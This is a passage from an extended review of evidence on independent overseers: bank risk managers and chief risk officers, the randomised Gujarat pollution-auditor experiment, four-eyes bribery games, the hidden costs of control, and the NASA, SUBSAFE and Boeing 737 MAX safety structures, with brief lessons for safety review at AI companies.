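Of the applications that needed a risk manager's approval, 28 per cent became loans, compared with 43 per cent of the others. Risk managers accepted about 80 per cent of the applications they reviewed, so most of those that did not become loans had not been refused. Applicants often approach several banks and take another offer. The two groups also differed in quality, so the gap does not measure the effect of requiring this second approval.

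Nobody can observe whether a refused borrower would have repaid this bank, so Berg infers it. He supposes that risk managers halve the default rate and remove a third of the loans. If the default rate without them is *p*, the refused loans must have a default rate of 2*p*, because

2/3 × *p*/2 + 1/3 × 2*p* = *p*.

If *p* is 5 per cent, 10 per cent of the refused loans would have defaulted. The working paper gives 15 per cent, which is correct if risk managers remove only a fifth of the loans. On either figure, at least 85 of every 100 refused borrowers would not have defaulted within two years.

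The refusals could still have been profitable, because a default costs much more than a good loan earns. The bank expected to recover about 69 per cent of the value of such loans after a default, and its margin was roughly 1 per cent a year. If it had made 100 of the refused loans, each of €100, and 10 had defaulted, it would have lost about €310 on those 10 and earned about €180 on the other 90 over the two years.

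That calculation assumes that the whole improvement came from refusals, but loan officers may also have brought better applications because they expected a risk manager to read their files. Berg's own comparison with the devil's advocate, who argued against proposed saints in the Catholic Church, suggests this. He says the Church rarely rejected a candidate, because the advocate's presence was enough to make the others behave. If half the improvement came from better applications, the refused loans would have defaulted at only 6 to 9 per cent, and at the lower end the bank would barely have gained by refusing them. The second approval would still have been worth having, but mainly for its effect on the loan officers.

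### Rank, pay and reporting line

The risk managers in Berg's study could veto individual loans, whereas a chief risk officer's influence depends more on her standing among the other executives. Studies of chief risk officers mostly compare different banks during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, so they have the same selection problem as the studies of board chairs.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of the strength and independence of risk management at 72 large American bank holding companies, which are the parent companies of banks. It combines the answers to six questions:

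- Does the bank have a chief risk officer, or someone equivalent?
- Is that person an executive officer?
- Is that person among the five best-paid executives?
- How large is their pay, leaving out shares and options, compared with the chief executive's total pay?
- Does the board's risk committee include an independent director with experience in finance?
- Does that committee meet more often than the average one?

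Principal component analysis, a statistical method, sets the weights so that the index captures as much of the variation in the answers as possible. Ellul and Yerramilli then compared the index with tail risk, which they define as the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year. The typical fall was 4.7 per cent.

Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk during the crisis, fewer bad loans, and better profits and share returns. A bank that scored one standard deviation higher had tail risk about 11 per cent lower. Over the period from 1995 to 2010, the reduction was between 5 and 13 per cent, depending on the method. A 13 per cent reduction would cut an average loss on the worst days from 4.7 per cent to about 4.1 per cent.

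Banks with higher scores seemed to hold fewer of the private mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Ellul and Yerramilli accounted for the especially large holdings of the biggest banks. An earlier draft also reported less derivatives trading at banks with higher scores, but the 2012 version does not.

A cautious bank may both take fewer risks and promote its risk officer, in which case the officer's rank is a sign of caution and not its cause. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this. Banks that did badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management in later years, and they did not strengthen it more than other banks did. The link with tail risk remains when each bank is compared with itself over time, which removes the effect of a permanently cautious culture. But a change of attitude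 could still lead a bank to cut its risks and promote its risk officer at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli think both explanations matter in practice and are very difficult to tell apart, although their further tests suggest that changing attitudes do not fully explain the link.

The index also provides little information about pay itself. American companies had to publish pay only for their five best-paid executives, and the risk officer was among them in about a fifth of the yearly records. For most of the other records, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed that the risk officer earned slightly less than the fifth-best-paid executive.

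Keys and colleagues looked at pay more directly, in a market where it might matter more. Many subprime lenders sold their mortgages on to investors, so they had less reason to care whether borrowers repaid. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009), in *Financial regulation and securitization*, found that stronger risk management departments partly offset this problem. As Ellul and Yerramilli describe the study, lenders made loans with lower default rates when the risk manager received a larger share of the total pay of the five best-paid executives. (Elsewhere they describe the measure as the relative power of the chief financial officer, which leaves some doubt about whose pay it was.)

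Of the bank studies, this one comes closest to the case of a product that harms outsiders, and it suggests that a powerful internal overseer can help even then. It does not show that raising a risk manager's pay would improve the loans. Keys and colleagues relied on chance variation in how easily lenders could sell their mortgages, not in how they paid their managers. A lender that cares about quality may both make better loans and pay its risk manager more.

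The main evidence on reporting lines comes from *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012). Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns between July 2007 and December 2008 than the other banks in the sample. Those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did worse. This fits the concern that a safety head who answers to the chief executive is not really independent. But of the 85 banks with detailed records, only seven had a risk officer who reported to the board and six had one who reported to the chief executive. One or two unusual banks could have produced the result, and the study could not correct for unmeasured differences between banks.

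Rank alone seemed to matter less. In the study's larger sample of 372 banks, neither a risk officer on the executive board nor a separate risk committee had a significant link with share returns in the crisis. This does not directly conflict with Ellul and Yerramilli's results, because their index combines rank with five other factors. Only an alternative version of their index includes reporting to the board. That version gave similar results, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reporting line either.

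Aebi and colleagues also found that banks with more independent boards did no better in the crisis, and in some comparisons did worse. They suggest that boards had pushed managers to take risks that looked good for shareholders at the time. If so, a risk officer who reports to the board will be only as cautious as the board wants.

None of these studies measures how much good business strong risk officers prevented. Such officers also look better when judged during a crisis. Aebi and colleagues point out that before 2007 a strict officer might have cost shareholders some of the high returns that rival banks were earning. Ellul and Yerramilli's longer record is somewhat reassuring because banks that scored higher had better returns on assets over the whole period, and outside the crisis their share returns were no different from those of lower-scoring banks.

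### When the law required risk officers

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made larger American banks set up a board risk committee and appoint a chief risk officer, who had to report to both that committee and the chief executive. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, treats the law as a natural experiment and finds no causal effect of these requirements on how much risk the banks took.

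This is the main result against Ellul and Yerramilli's interpretation, and the design is better suited to finding causes because the banks did not choose the change. One possible explanation is that oversight had opposite effects at different banks, with some discovering that they were taking too much risk and others taking more because they trusted the new overseers. The law may also have changed little at the biggest banks, since all the banks in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample already had a chief risk officer or an equivalent by 2008.

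A legal requirement can also create the post without giving its holder any influence. The rule in Berg's bank was much more specific, as it set out which loans needed a risk manager's agreement. That difference may explain why one change had a large effect and the other had none, though the two studies also measure different things.

A later study, *Risk governance*, is more favourable to the regulators. It found that American bank holding companies performed better if they adopted board-level practices for setting how much risk to accept, though this is only a correlation.

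### What lending has that rare disasters lack

Berg could measure the effect of a second approval because the bank made thousands of similar decisions and a fair number of the loans defaulted. A researcher needs about 900 loans in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the default rate from 5 to 2.5 per cent. If an accident happened once in 1,000 releases and oversight halved that rate, the researcher would need about 47,000 releases in each group for the same chance of detecting the change. An AI company will never make that many major releases, and each one will differ from the last.

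The large number of loans also helped the bank manage its overseers. Risk managers had an implicit commitment to accept a certain share of applications, which limited how timid they could be. Such a commitment works when the mix of applications changes slowly. A head of safety who reviews four releases a year cannot sensibly have a quota, because all four or none of them may be safe.

Mortgage files are also easy to judge from a distance. The risk managers in Berg's study did well without meeting a single applicant, because income, debts and house prices are general knowledge that is easy to pass on. A new model's weaknesses are harder to record in a file. One bad mortgage also costs the bank at most a small part of its capital, so the bank can survive its mistakes and learn from them.

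Bank-wide failure in a crisis is a better comparison for severe harm, but there is much less evidence about it. Ellul and Yerramilli studied 72 banks, and Aebi and colleagues studied 85 with detailed records, but both relied mainly on one crisis for evidence about the worst losses. A risk officer who guarded well against falling house prices in 2007 might have missed a different danger.

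## Experiments on auditors, approvers and control

Berg's bank never changed how it paid its risk managers, so its records cannot show how much their pay mattered. In an experiment, researchers can change an overseer's pay or powers. They can also choose at random whom the change affects, which avoids the selection problem that weakens most of the evidence from companies and banks.

### Auditors in Gujarat

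In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, ordered industrial plants that were likely to pollute heavily to send the state's pollution regulator an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, which is how outside audits work almost everywhere else. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

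In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year experiment they ran on this system with the regulator. The system already had strong safeguards on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for inaccurate reports. Yet regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, while the visits and laboratory tests for a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were presumably reporting measurements they had never taken.

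The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. For 240 of them nothing changed. For the other 233, which the researchers picked at random, the rules changed in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random fifth of the auditor's readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
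4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at some of the plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements in both groups.

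Under the old rules, auditors reported that 73 per cent of plants emitted airborne particles at between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit, and that only 7 per cent exceeded it. The colleges found 19 per cent of plants in that range and 59 per cent over the limit. An auditor who invents a reading has reason to put it just below the limit, because the plant then appears to comply and the reading doesn't stand out. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

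The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 per cent and the average understatement of pollution by nearly 70 per cent. Some false reporting continued, and auditors still put 39 per cent of particle readings in the narrow band, compared with the 14 per cent that the colleges found there.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. These firms were about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules than under the old ones, so the change in reporting cannot be explained only by the new rules attracting more honest firms.

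The experiment therefore isolates the overseer's agency cost. The old auditors were certified, belonged to separate firms and had no part in running the plants, so they would have looked independent on an organisation chart. They still misreported on a large scale, because a plant could respond to an honest report by hiring a more lenient auditor next time.

### What honest reports did to pollution

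This experiment also measured pollution, a harm to outsiders, whereas studies of companies and banks mostly measure what happens to shareholders. About six months after the last audit, plants under the new rules were emitting on average 0.21 standard deviations less pollution than the other plants. Nearly all of the improvement was in waste water.

The size of this effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to 0.14 or 0.11, depending on the cap. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are genuine, because those plants had a history of violations and other samples from them were also far above average.

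The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. They probably did so because the regulator mainly punished large breaches. When its own inspectors found a plant less than 1.5 times over the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the electricity in under 10 per cent of cases. For plants more than ten times over the limit, it did so in over 70 per cent. A plant slightly over the limit was therefore unlikely to face either penalty, even if its auditor reported honestly. When an overseer can only report, better information from it changes behaviour only to the extent that someone else is willing to act on it.

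Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, mostly from cleaner surroundings, though they call these figures "far from definitive". Measuring only shareholder value would have left out most of the benefit, and the plants' owners would have had good reason to vote against the reform.

### Why the package cannot be taken apart

Each of the 233 plants received all the changes, so the experiment cannot show which one mattered most. Testing them one at a time would have required many more plants.

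It might also have been misleading, because each change depends on the others. An auditor who is paid more but faces no rechecks can keep the extra money, or pass some of it back to the plant, and go on inventing numbers. If the plant still chooses its auditor, a reputation for leniency helps the auditor win work, which weakens the effect of rechecks. A randomly assigned auditor will still skip the measurements if the fee does not cover their cost.

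There is tentative evidence that the accuracy bonus itself helped. When it began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. But no group of plants received all the other changes without the bonus, and the jump could have other causes, because the researchers also reassigned the auditors that year and more firms took part.

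The other hint is that an audit firm reported more accurately on plants under the old rules after the colleges had rechecked one such plant that it audited. Fear of discovery seems to help even when the plant still selects and pays the auditor, though Duflo and colleagues regard this evidence as tentative too.

In Buenos Aires, Di Tella and Schargrodsky found that higher wages reduced corruption in hospital purchasing only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. Strobl and Xia compared a credit rating agency paid by the companies it rates with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. This comparison helps isolate the effect of who pays, but the agencies were not assigned at random.

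An organisation that copies only one part of the Gujarat package cannot count on the same result. For example, a company might pay its reviewers from a separate budget but let the head of product choose them, or an AI company might let outside evaluators publish freely but decide each year whether to rehire them. In both cases, the overseers still have a reason to please those they check.

### A second signature

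Anti-corruption bodies often recommend the "four-eyes principle", a rule that at least two people must take part in a piece of business. Schickora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested it with 192 participants at the University of Munich. They played a game whose instructions never mentioned bribery, though its structure was that of a bribe:

1. One player, the briber, has 12 units of money and offers some of it to another player, the official.
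2. The official accepts or rejects the offer. Accepting triples the money. An official who rejects it keeps only the original amount, and the public receives the rest.
3. An official who has accepted can then do the briber a favour. It earns the briber 16 units, but it costs the official 4 and the public 24. If the official does nothing, the public loses only 4.

A unit was worth 5 cents, and participants earned €14.37 on average. Harm to the "public" was real because it reduced either the earnings of four other participants or a donation to the charity Doctors without Borders.

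In a single round, a selfish official would take the money and do nothing, and a briber who foresaw this would offer nothing. But the same people played together for ten rounds, so an official who returned the favour could hope for more bribes.

In some sessions, two officials had to decide together. They first voted separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's votes and voted again, and if they still disagreed they could exchange messages for a minute. If that failed too, the honest choice won, so either official could veto a corrupt deal.

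| Who decides | Corrupt deals completed | Average bribe (units) | Average harm to the public (per participant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One official, one briber | 25% | 3.18 | €2.90 |
| One official per deal, two bribers in the group | 25% | 3.16 | €3.49 |
| Two officials, each receiving the full bribe | 47% | 3.58 | €5.13 |
| Two officials sharing each bribe, two bribers | 42% | 4.15 | €5.38 |

Two officials, each with a veto, completed more than 40 per cent of corrupt deals, compared with 25 per cent for one official. If having a partner had not changed how anyone voted, the veto could only have reduced corruption, to about 6 per cent (0.25 × 0.25) if the two votes were unrelated. The 192 participants formed only 64 separate groups, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the differences between one official and two are statistically significant.

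Schickora attributes this to how pairs reasoned. A corrupt bargain is fragile because neither side can go to court if the other breaks it. Pairs were better than individuals at keeping it going. They were more likely to return the favour after a large bribe and, if anything, less likely after a small one, so the briber learned to pay well. In their messages, arguments about profit displaced arguments about the harm to others.

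Schickora's experiment isolates the effect of adding a second approver who has the same financial incentives as the first, which made outcomes worse. This makes it more plausible that the second approval at Berg's bank worked because the risk managers had different incentives, not merely because a second person read the file. Schickora's result is less relevant to honest mistakes, which a second reader with the same incentives might still catch. All of his pairs could also talk before a veto took effect, so requiring the two officials to vote in secret might have worked better.

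Other evidence on the four-eyes principle is mixed. In *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019), requiring two people to agree before offering a bribe made no difference when people played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. By contrast, repetition went with more corruption when two people had to agree to return the favour. Lambsdorff's *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust* includes the four-eyes principle among six examples of anti-corruption practice that can be costly, ineffective or counterproductive.

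### How people respond to control

People who would have worked hard voluntarily may do less when someone forces them to meet a minimum, a cost of oversight that is missing from Brickley and colleagues' list. Falk and Kosfeld (2006) tested this in a laboratory game in which one participant chose how much costly effort to make for another. The second participant could leave the choice free or impose a minimum. Average effort was lower when the second participant imposed a minimum, which Falk and Kosfeld attributed to a feeling of being mistrusted.

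Imposing a minimum has two opposite effects. Let *s* be the share of people who would have done less than the minimum, and *G* the average amount by which it raises their effort. Let *R* be the average reduction among everyone else. Control raises total effort only if

*s* × *G* > (1 − *s*) × *R*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 people in 100 would do nothing and the rest would each do 30 units of work. Requiring at least 10 units from everyone adds 300 units from the first group, but the total falls if the other 70 each cut their effort by more than about 4.3 units. In Falk and Kosfeld's experiment, the reductions in effort outweighed the gain.

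Later experiments suggest that the hidden cost of control is often smaller. In *Hidden Costs of Control*, Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010) repeated the low-minimum and medium-minimum versions of the game three times, with 364 students from different groups. They say their results "largely conflict" with the original. People did resent control, but mostly not enough to make it a bad choice for the person imposing it. The size of the hidden costs seems to vary a lot with the people involved, so a company should not assume that they will exceed the gains.

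How the minimum is set also seems to matter. Kessler and Leider found in 2012 that a minimum both sides had agreed on often did not reduce effort. In a later experiment, the reduction in effort disappeared when the minimum bound both parties. This suggests that a safety review will cause less resentment if every team has to pass it than if the company imposes it on one team it distrusts.

Good relations between overseers and the people they oversee do not necessarily stop control from discouraging effort. *Team Building and Hidden Costs of Control* (Riener and Wiederhold, 2016) describes a laboratory experiment in which some participants first played a coordination game together while others worked alone. Those who had played together made more effort afterwards, with or without control, but control discouraged them more. A product team that has worked closely with its safety reviewers might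 take a sudden formal veto worse than a team that did not know them.

In all these games, the person who imposes control also profits from the effort. A separate overseer with no share in the profit might seem less insulting, or more intrusive. The games also measure the effect of control on average effort. Where one careless person can cause an accident, though, raising the effort of the worst 30 people in a group of 100 may be worth some lost enthusiasm among the other 70.

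### Holding on to authority

Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority assumes that people value authority for what it gets them. In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) tested this assumption with a game in which one player could keep the right to decide or delegate it to a partner. Players often kept it even when delegating would have earned them more money, apparently because they valued authority for its own sake.

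This isolates a private benefit of holding authority, which can stop a useful separation from happening. Brickley and colleagues inferred from the rarity of independent chairs that most companies did not need one. But if chief executives enjoy being chair for its own sake, some may resist a split even when it would benefit them financially. Overseers may also want control for its own sake. For example, a safety head may insist on approving small changes that the product team could safely decide alone.

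Fehr and colleagues also found that those who held authority put in more effort than was worthwhile, while many of their subordinates put in less than their own financial interest justified. In Aghion and Tirole's model, subordinates investigate less when someone may overrule them, but only as far as their own interest justifies. The experiment suggests that the loss of initiative can be larger than the model predicts, and that an overseer makes up for only part of it, even by working harder than is worthwhile.

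### What an experiment cannot reproduce

The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence in any of these fields that changing who selects, pays and rechecks overseers changes what they report. But the change worked because the colleges could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet a few days later. Nobody can measure a danger that has not yet appeared in that way.

If a company made four major decisions a year and gave each a one-in-five chance of being rechecked, there would be a 41 per cent chance (0.8⁴) that it rechecked none, but with so few decisions it could recheck them all. A harder problem is that a second reviewer who uses the same tests may repeat the first one's mistake. The Gujarat bonus rewarded auditors for agreeing with the colleges' readings, which was reasonable because those readings were close to the truth. Where nobody knows the truth, the same bonus would reward reviewers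 for agreeing with each other.

The experiments were also short. Schickora's participants spent less than 90 minutes together and never learned who their partners were, whereas a safety head and a product head may exchange favours for years. Even in the two-year Gujarat experiment, Duflo and colleagues warn that the recheckers might eventually start to collude with the auditors. Frequent rotation would make collusion harder, but it would give auditors less time to learn a client's business. Where that learning takes a long time, they suggest assigning an auditor to the same client for more than a year.

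Students with a few euros at stake are poor substitutes for experts whose careers depend on a decision. The Gujarat auditors, who earned their living from the plants they audited, are a better comparison. But their task was routine. An auditor who writes down a reading he never took knows it is false, whereas an expert judging an unfamiliar risk has to decide how much doubt is acceptable, and commercial pressure can influence that judgement without her noticing.

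## Accident investigations in spaceflight, submarines and aviation

In January 2003, experts at NASA had to judge an unfamiliar risk under pressure to keep to a schedule. About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and struck the left wing. During the 16-day flight, managers decided that the strike did not endanger the crew. As the shuttle returned through the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing and Columbia broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

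Official investigators can read internal emails and question witnesses, so they learn how oversight worked in practice as well as on paper. Useful questions for each case are who could approve or stop the activity, what they knew, who paid them, and whose decision stood when they disagreed with the people running it.

### NASA before the Columbia accident

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the shuttle programme held all authority over schedule, cost, safety, technical requirements and waivers, which are permissions to fly even though something does not meet a requirement. The managers who had to launch on time therefore also decided how strictly to apply the safety rules. NASA listed 4,222 items whose failure would destroy the shuttle and its crew. Of these, 3,233 had waivers, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in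 ten years. Stephen Turcotte, a member of the investigation board, said that the programme "should not be deciding its own margins" (Warwick, FlightGlobal).

NASA had separate safety staff, including a headquarters office that signed the safety certificate for each launch. But the safety staff who worked with the shuttle from day to day belonged to NASA's space centres. The programmes paid for their services, so a programme with less money could buy less checking. One official in Houston represented the space centre, the shuttle programme and the headquarters safety office at once. Before each launch, this official ran a safety review for headquarters that partly assessed the official's own work.

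In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the safety office had formal authority over a launch but little real authority. The investigators noted that safety staff who objected in a meeting almost always faced people who had more information and could do more analysis.

The managers also had a deadline of 19 February 2004 for launching an important section of the International Space Station. The station was over budget and behind schedule, and NASA needed to convince the White House and Congress that it could keep to a plan. The date was realistic when managers chose it in 2001, but delays used up the spare time until meeting it would have taken ten launches in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the day. Senior managers told the investigators that there was no undue pressure, but the investigators believed the workforce, who said there was.

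In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank had hit a booster rocket on another flight. Managers had classed every earlier known loss of this kind as an anomaly, but they put this one in a less serious category and set the deadline for explaining it after the next launch. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing Columbia's flight, had attended the review that accepted the reasoning for this, and she later called that reasoning "lousy" in an email. She was also responsible for preparing the launch after Columbia's, and most of her questions about the strike on Columbia concerned its effect on that launch.

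Engineers assessing the damage wanted the military to photograph the wing. Staff at NASA and one of its contractors made three separate requests, and a manager had already contacted the Defense Department when Ham stopped the effort. Managers would not ask for pictures without proof that the wing was badly damaged, which the engineers could not provide without the pictures. NASA normally required its staff to show that a flight was safe, but here the engineers had to show that it was unsafe. Safety staff attended the meetings but said very little, and the most senior safety official at headquarters deferred to the programme's managers.

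Better pay and higher rank for the safety staff might not have saved Columbia, because the engineers' analysis was wrong. They estimated the damage with a mathematical tool, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects the tool was designed to model. The tool predicted dangerous damage, but the engineers thought it exaggerated and reported no threat to the flight. A safety contractor asked the team's safety representative about the analysis, and the representative called it adequate. An overseer with a secure salary and the same evidence could easily have agreed. The investigators thought that a strong safety organisation would have tested how well the wing panels resisted foam, as they did themselves after the accident.

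NASA had received similar warnings before. In 1986 the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to a teleconference the day before that shuttle's fatal launch. It recommended a safety office with direct authority throughout NASA and independence from the programmes. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA created the office but gave its head no direct authority and left safety work dependent on other parts of the agency for funding. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, criticised this arrangement in 1990, and a 1999 review found that safety work still had too little independence. In 2002 a task force proposed that an independent safety body hold one of "three keys" to each launch, so that it could stop any flight.

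NASA had a separate safety office for more than sixteen years but gave it little power. Many studies of companies and banks record only whether a separate chair or a risk officer exists. A study that treated NASA's safety office the same way would have counted NASA as a case of separation.

### The authority that investigators recommended

The investigators did not simply ask for another inspector. They wanted to take several decisions away from the shuttle programme and give them to an independent technical authority, which would:

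- set the technical standards, and alone grant waivers from them
- decide which events count as anomalies
- analyse hazards across the whole shuttle
- verify for itself that the shuttle was ready to launch.

The authority would get its funding directly from NASA headquarters and have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under this arrangement, the shuttle's managers could not have downgraded the foam loss of October 2002 on their own. This matters because a problem's classification determines how much attention it gets before anyone decides whether to fly.

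To support the recommendation, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA with three organisations it considered successful. Two were the US Navy's programmes for submarine safety and nuclear propulsion. The third was the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit body that independently checks whether rockets are ready to launch satellites for the US Air Force. Launches that it checked failed 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial launches. The Air Force may also have bought more reliable rockets or paid for more testing, so the independent checks may not account for the whole difference.

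The investigators also warned that extra layers of protection make an organisation more complex and can create new ways for it to fail. NASA already had so many overlapping safety roles that it was hard to tell who was responsible for what. Adding an independent body without abolishing some of the older roles would have increased this cost of shared authority.

### What NASA did with the recommendation

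NASA staff accepted much of this. *Organizational Structure*, a chapter of NASA's follow-up study, applied the criticism to the whole agency and called for systematic checks and balances. By 2005 NASA had an Independent Technical Authority under its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese. But SpaceNews reported that at a NASA conference that year, a space station programme employee told managers that changes did not necessarily reach people below management and had "no buy-in at the grassroots level".

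An outside panel checking whether NASA was ready to fly again judged 12 of 15 recommended improvements complete before the shuttle Discovery took off in July 2005 (Kestenbaum, 2005). Seven of its 26 members were much less satisfied. They blamed poor leadership for persistent cultural problems and a decline in engineering rigour, according to *Task group panelists blast space shuttle management* (Harwood, 2005). Richard Covey, a former astronaut who co-chaired the panel, thought NASA was handling risk appropriately. Panel members had watched the same organisation for months and still disagreed about whether its oversight had improved, so an outsider is unlikely to settle the question by reading the new rules.

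NASA soon moved the powers from a separate authority run from the chief engineer's office to senior engineering, safety and medical officials, many of them at the space centres. Their funding and chain of command lie outside the programmes, and they can take a disagreement up level by level to the head of the agency. They can get information more easily because they work close to the hardware. However, they are also closer to the people they check, and their centres depend on the programmes for much of their work.

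The arrangement was still in dispute in July 2025, when several hundred current and former NASA employees signed the Voyager Declaration, an open letter objecting to any change in technical authority made for reasons other than safety. The letter is evidence of their concern but does not establish that flights had become more dangerous.

Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, analysed the risks of the Independent Technical Authority in 2005, when it was new. System dynamics is a way of simulating how several quantities affect each other over time. In a safety organisation, one important loop runs like this:

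1. The authority does its job well, and accidents become rare.
2. Managers conclude that the risk is low and move money and good engineers to other work.
3. The authority's checks become weaker and its staff lose influence.
4. Risk rises, but nobody notices until something goes wrong.

In the team's simulations, the authority sometimes kept its influence for years and sometimes started well and then declined quickly. The results depend on assumptions about how people react to success, so they can't be used to estimate the probability of either outcome. The economic models of oversight treat the overseer's powers as fixed, whereas the simulations suggest that an organisation may separate safety from operations successfully and then lose the benefit because of how people react to that success.

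### How the US Navy divides power over submarine safety

The American submarine Thresher sank in April 1963 with 129 people on board. Two months later the Navy started SUBSAFE, a programme to keep water out of its submarines and help them resurface if they flood. The Navy restricted each existing submarine's diving depth and manoeuvres until independent staff had recertified it.

SUBSAFE divides authority among three parties:

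- The programme manager is in charge of building or maintaining the submarines and answers for cost and schedule.
- The technical authority sets the requirements and decides which solutions are acceptable. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that this was the role of the naval engineering office he belonged to.
- The safety and quality office checks that the work meets the requirements and that people have followed the procedures.

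A programme manager who wants an exception needs approval from both of the others. The manager can still choose between acceptable designs, so the technical authority does not take over the project. This resembles the division that Aghion and Tirole's model supports, because the overseers enforce known rules and leave the search for good solutions to others.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that SUBSAFE's requirements were clear and that the Navy rarely granted exceptions. The programme was also relatively free of budget pressure. At NASA, by contrast, the same manager had to weigh safety against cost and schedule.

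The Navy's separate nuclear propulsion programme complicates the argument for independent safety departments, because it makes the engineers who own the technical requirements responsible for safety, rather than a safety office that only monitors them. The programme's director serves for at least eight years, whereas the Gujarat rules forced auditors to move on after three. Long service gives overseers time to learn but risks making them too comfortable with the people they oversee. The programme tries to counter this risk by encouraging dissent. When nobody offers a minority opinion, managers must examine the proposal critically themselves.

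By the Navy's count, it lost 16 submarines for reasons other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. Since then it has lost one at sea, the Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. At the earlier rate it would have lost about 20 by now, so luck cannot explain the improvement. But nuclear power, stronger materials and better training all arrived in the same period, and the Navy never ran a comparable fleet without SUBSAFE.

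The Navy also had advantages that few companies have. It had no competitor selling submarines to the same customer, and it could keep a vessel in port or in shallow water while engineers finished their checks. Its losses had a clear physical cause that engineers could write requirements for. The record is good evidence that strict separation can work for a long time under these conditions. It is little help in judging how much useful work the checks delayed, or whether a less strict system would have been almost as safe.

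### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, lets Boeing employees do much of the checking of Boeing's aircraft. Boeing pays and manages these "authorised representatives", but they act on the FAA's behalf when they check a design. The FAA delegates this work because Boeing's engineers know details of an aircraft that the regulator's staff would need months to learn, and because it would have to hire many more specialists to do all the checking itself.

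Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. Each time, a false reading from a single sensor caused new flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the longest official account of how Boeing and the FAA approved the aircraft. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the report's five themes, including production pressure from competition with Airbus, a culture of concealment, and "conflicted representation", the committee's term for the divided loyalty of Boeing employees who acted on the FAA's behalf.

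The committee found several cases in which representatives failed to give the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer. In some of these cases, according to Business Jet Traveler, a representative raised a concern inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass it on to the FAA, and Boeing did not adequately change the design. Boeing knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator, while federal guidelines are based on pilots responding within four. No rule required Boeing to tell the FAA.

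The committee also obtained Boeing's 2016 survey of its representatives. Of the respondents, 39 per cent perceived possible undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The representatives worked for the company they checked and depended on it for pay and promotion, so they could not replace a lost client as the Gujarat auditors could.

Pay cannot explain everything, though. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). Those managers worked for the government but sided with the company, perhaps because they saw helping the industry as part of their job, or because Boeing had more information to argue with. Making every representative a government employee would not have removed this problem.

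The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, but a special committee appointed by the US transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was basically sound and that the FAA should keep it. The two views are partly compatible, because delegation may work well for thousands of routine checks and badly for a new system whose danger the company has reason to play down.

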